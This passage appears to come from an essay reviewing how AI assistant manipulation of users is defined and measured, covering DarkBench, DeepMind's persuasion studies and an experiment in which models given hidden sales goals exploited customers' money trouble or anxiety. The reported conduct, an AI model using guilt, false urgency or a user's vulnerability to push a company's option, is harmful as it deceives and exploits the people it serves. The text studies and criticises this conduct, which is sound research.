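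An assistant also treats many people the same way, so its developers are choosing a policy. Suppose that a thousand users describe pain like Victor's and ignore the first warning, and that 50 of them are having heart attacks. If a second warning gets one in ten to call an ambulance, whether or not they are ill, it helps 5 people who need treatment and sends 95 to hospital unnecessarily, which is probably worth it. Now suppose that a thousand people have decided to resign after thinking it over, and that 300 of them would regret it. If repeated warnings stop one in ten, they save 30 people from a mistake and talk 70 out of a good decision. These numbers are invented, but repetition that adds no information will generally affect both the people who need the warning and the people who don't, so it is worth using only when missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

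It is also unclear whether an assistant intends anything. *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk 2022) contrasts online systems with Iago. Once Emilia exposes Iago, everyone knows that he manipulated Othello and roughly how to feel about it, but people who find out that an app has been steering them often don't know whom to be angry with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones increase use, which could lead it to use guilt trips that nobody planned. We could say that manipulation never requires an intention, or that it always does and so the algorithm manipulates no one, but according to the encyclopedia, many people will probably dislike both answers. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, whose chapter Jongepier and Klenk summarise, suggest that we might talk as if machines manipulate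 us even if they don't literally do so. Or we could blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. This last option is probably the most useful to Ben, because he can complain to the company without settling whether its software had intentions.

Klenk argues that a machine manipulates people if it influences them without regard to their reasons. In 2021 he suspected that machines could hardly avoid this, because most couldn't understand cause and effect, let alone what counts as a reason. That argument is much weaker now that an assistant can explain to Victor why his pain is dangerous and change its advice when he mentions a bruise.

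*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about AI alignment, is pessimistic about finding any principled line between counsel and manipulation, partly because people tend to call an influence counsel if they approve of it and manipulation if they don't. This may explain some of the disagreement about Grace, since a judge who thinks she should keep her job will be more inclined to hear the reminders as advice. The essay also rejects the idea of building an AI with no stake in what its users end up wanting, because nobody can explain a difficult point well without caring whether the listener understands it. That seems right. Victor's assistant should be trying to get him to hospital, as long as it does so by telling him what he needs to know.

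### What researchers have measured

Researchers who test assistants for manipulation can score the tactic, the user's awareness of it, or its effect on what the user thinks or does. These measures can give different results. Ben might notice the line about colleagues and either cancel anyway or keep paying.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) scored only tactics. They sent 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of "dark pattern", and had three of those models judge the replies. A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their intentions. On average, 48% of replies contained the targeted pattern. The rate for user retention, one of the six kinds, averaged 77% and ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

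All of these models are now old. The retention category also covers chatbots that try to seem like friends, so a model could score badly without asking anyone to stay. Kran and colleagues took one reply per prompt, so they couldn't have detected repetition like that of Grace's assistant. They note that nagging, and shaming people who decline an offer, might appear in products they didn't test.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured effects as well as tactics. It reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with the model or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a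 petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in every conversation and, in half the experimental conditions, also told it to use manipulative tactics.

In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% when they hadn't. The cues included appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Yet the two versions of the model were often about equally persuasive. Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, which fits the earlier finding that people donated less often when a persuader tried to make them feel guilty. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

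A judge that counted every appeal to fear would mark down Victor's assistant too, so the rate of cues doesn't measure how often an assistant does wrong. A good argument may change an opinion as easily as a bad one, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy. They didn't measure whether participants noticed the tactics.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured whether shoppers noticed an AI assistant's persuasion. In two experiments with 2,012 people and five leading models, only 22.3% of those who chatted with a persuasive assistant reported any bias, and they identified the promoted products with 17.9% accuracy. Warnings and labels raised accuracy to 35.1%. These results are worrying if you object to hidden influence. But an assistant that begged customers to buy would score well on a test of awareness, because everybody would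 notice the begging.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) is better suited to studying open pressure. Each participant read 28 messages from an assistant, 10 of which were scripted dark patterns. The study recorded whether people flagged a message as suspicious, whether they went along with it, and how much manipulation they thought there had been overall. Combining the first two measures could identify people who, like Tonya, see the pressure and give in anyway, but researchers would still have to ask them why.

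*CogManip* (2026) comes closest to measuring intention. It covers longer conversations and 15 kinds of manipulation, and describes tactics such as emotional blackmail. A second model compares the assistant's private reasoning with what it said to the user, and scores any strategy the assistant both planned and used, however faintly. It also looks for changes in the user's behaviour. This could expose a calculated guilt trip, but a plan alone isn't enough to show manipulation. Victor's assistant, for example, might write privately that he is playing down his symptoms and that it should be firm.

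In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios and found little sign that some were more manipulative than others across tasks. When they ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative as a seller. Six models are too few for precise correlations, but a good result in one task is weak evidence about another. The tasks mostly involved misleading others, such as giving false answers about a product, and had little to do with nagging or guilt. Zaman and colleagues scored what the models did and made no claims about what they intended.

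### Changing the facts

To find out whether an assistant would use a tactic without a reason, one can change the situation and run it again. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended without instructions to favour either. Then they told it, as a company might, to get the customer to choose the other.

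In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With a sales goal, it recommended the voucher and used her lack of money as a reason, in a reply that began "Considering how tight things are right now."

To check whether models were exploiting such remarks, Jiang and colleagues paired each one with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They calculated how much the sales goal increased exploitation of vulnerable customers, then subtracted the increase for other customers. Suppose the goal raises the exploitation rate from 2% to 15% for customers short of money and from 2% to 5% for the rest. The effect of targeting is then 13 − 3 = 10 percentage points.

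Across nine open-source models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Saying they had nobody to talk to made no difference, and customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who knew more. Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. Gemini models followed an open instruction to sell in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so a capable assistant doesn't have to push it.

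| Test | Tactic | User's awareness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *AI Watchdog* | Scripted in advance | Yes | Yes |
| *CogManip* | Yes | No | Changes in the user's behaviour |
| Zaman and colleagues | Yes | No | In some tasks |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

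None of these tests shows whether the user reasoned badly, and most would miss an assistant that keeps returning to the same subject. Changing the facts could help with both Ben and Grace. Researchers could give an assistant Ben's request twice, once with records showing that his colleagues rely on the software and once with records showing that they never open it. If the assistant says both times that his colleagues will be let down, it isn't responding to the records. For Grace, researchers could count how often an assistant repeats an objection after she has answered it, and compare that with how often it speaks up when she reveals a new risk.

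People would still have to judge some of the replies, and they wouldn't always agree. Two people who labelled 300 replies for Jiang and colleagues agreed closely on whether the assistant was pushing an option, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on whether it was exploiting what the customer had said, scoring 0.69.
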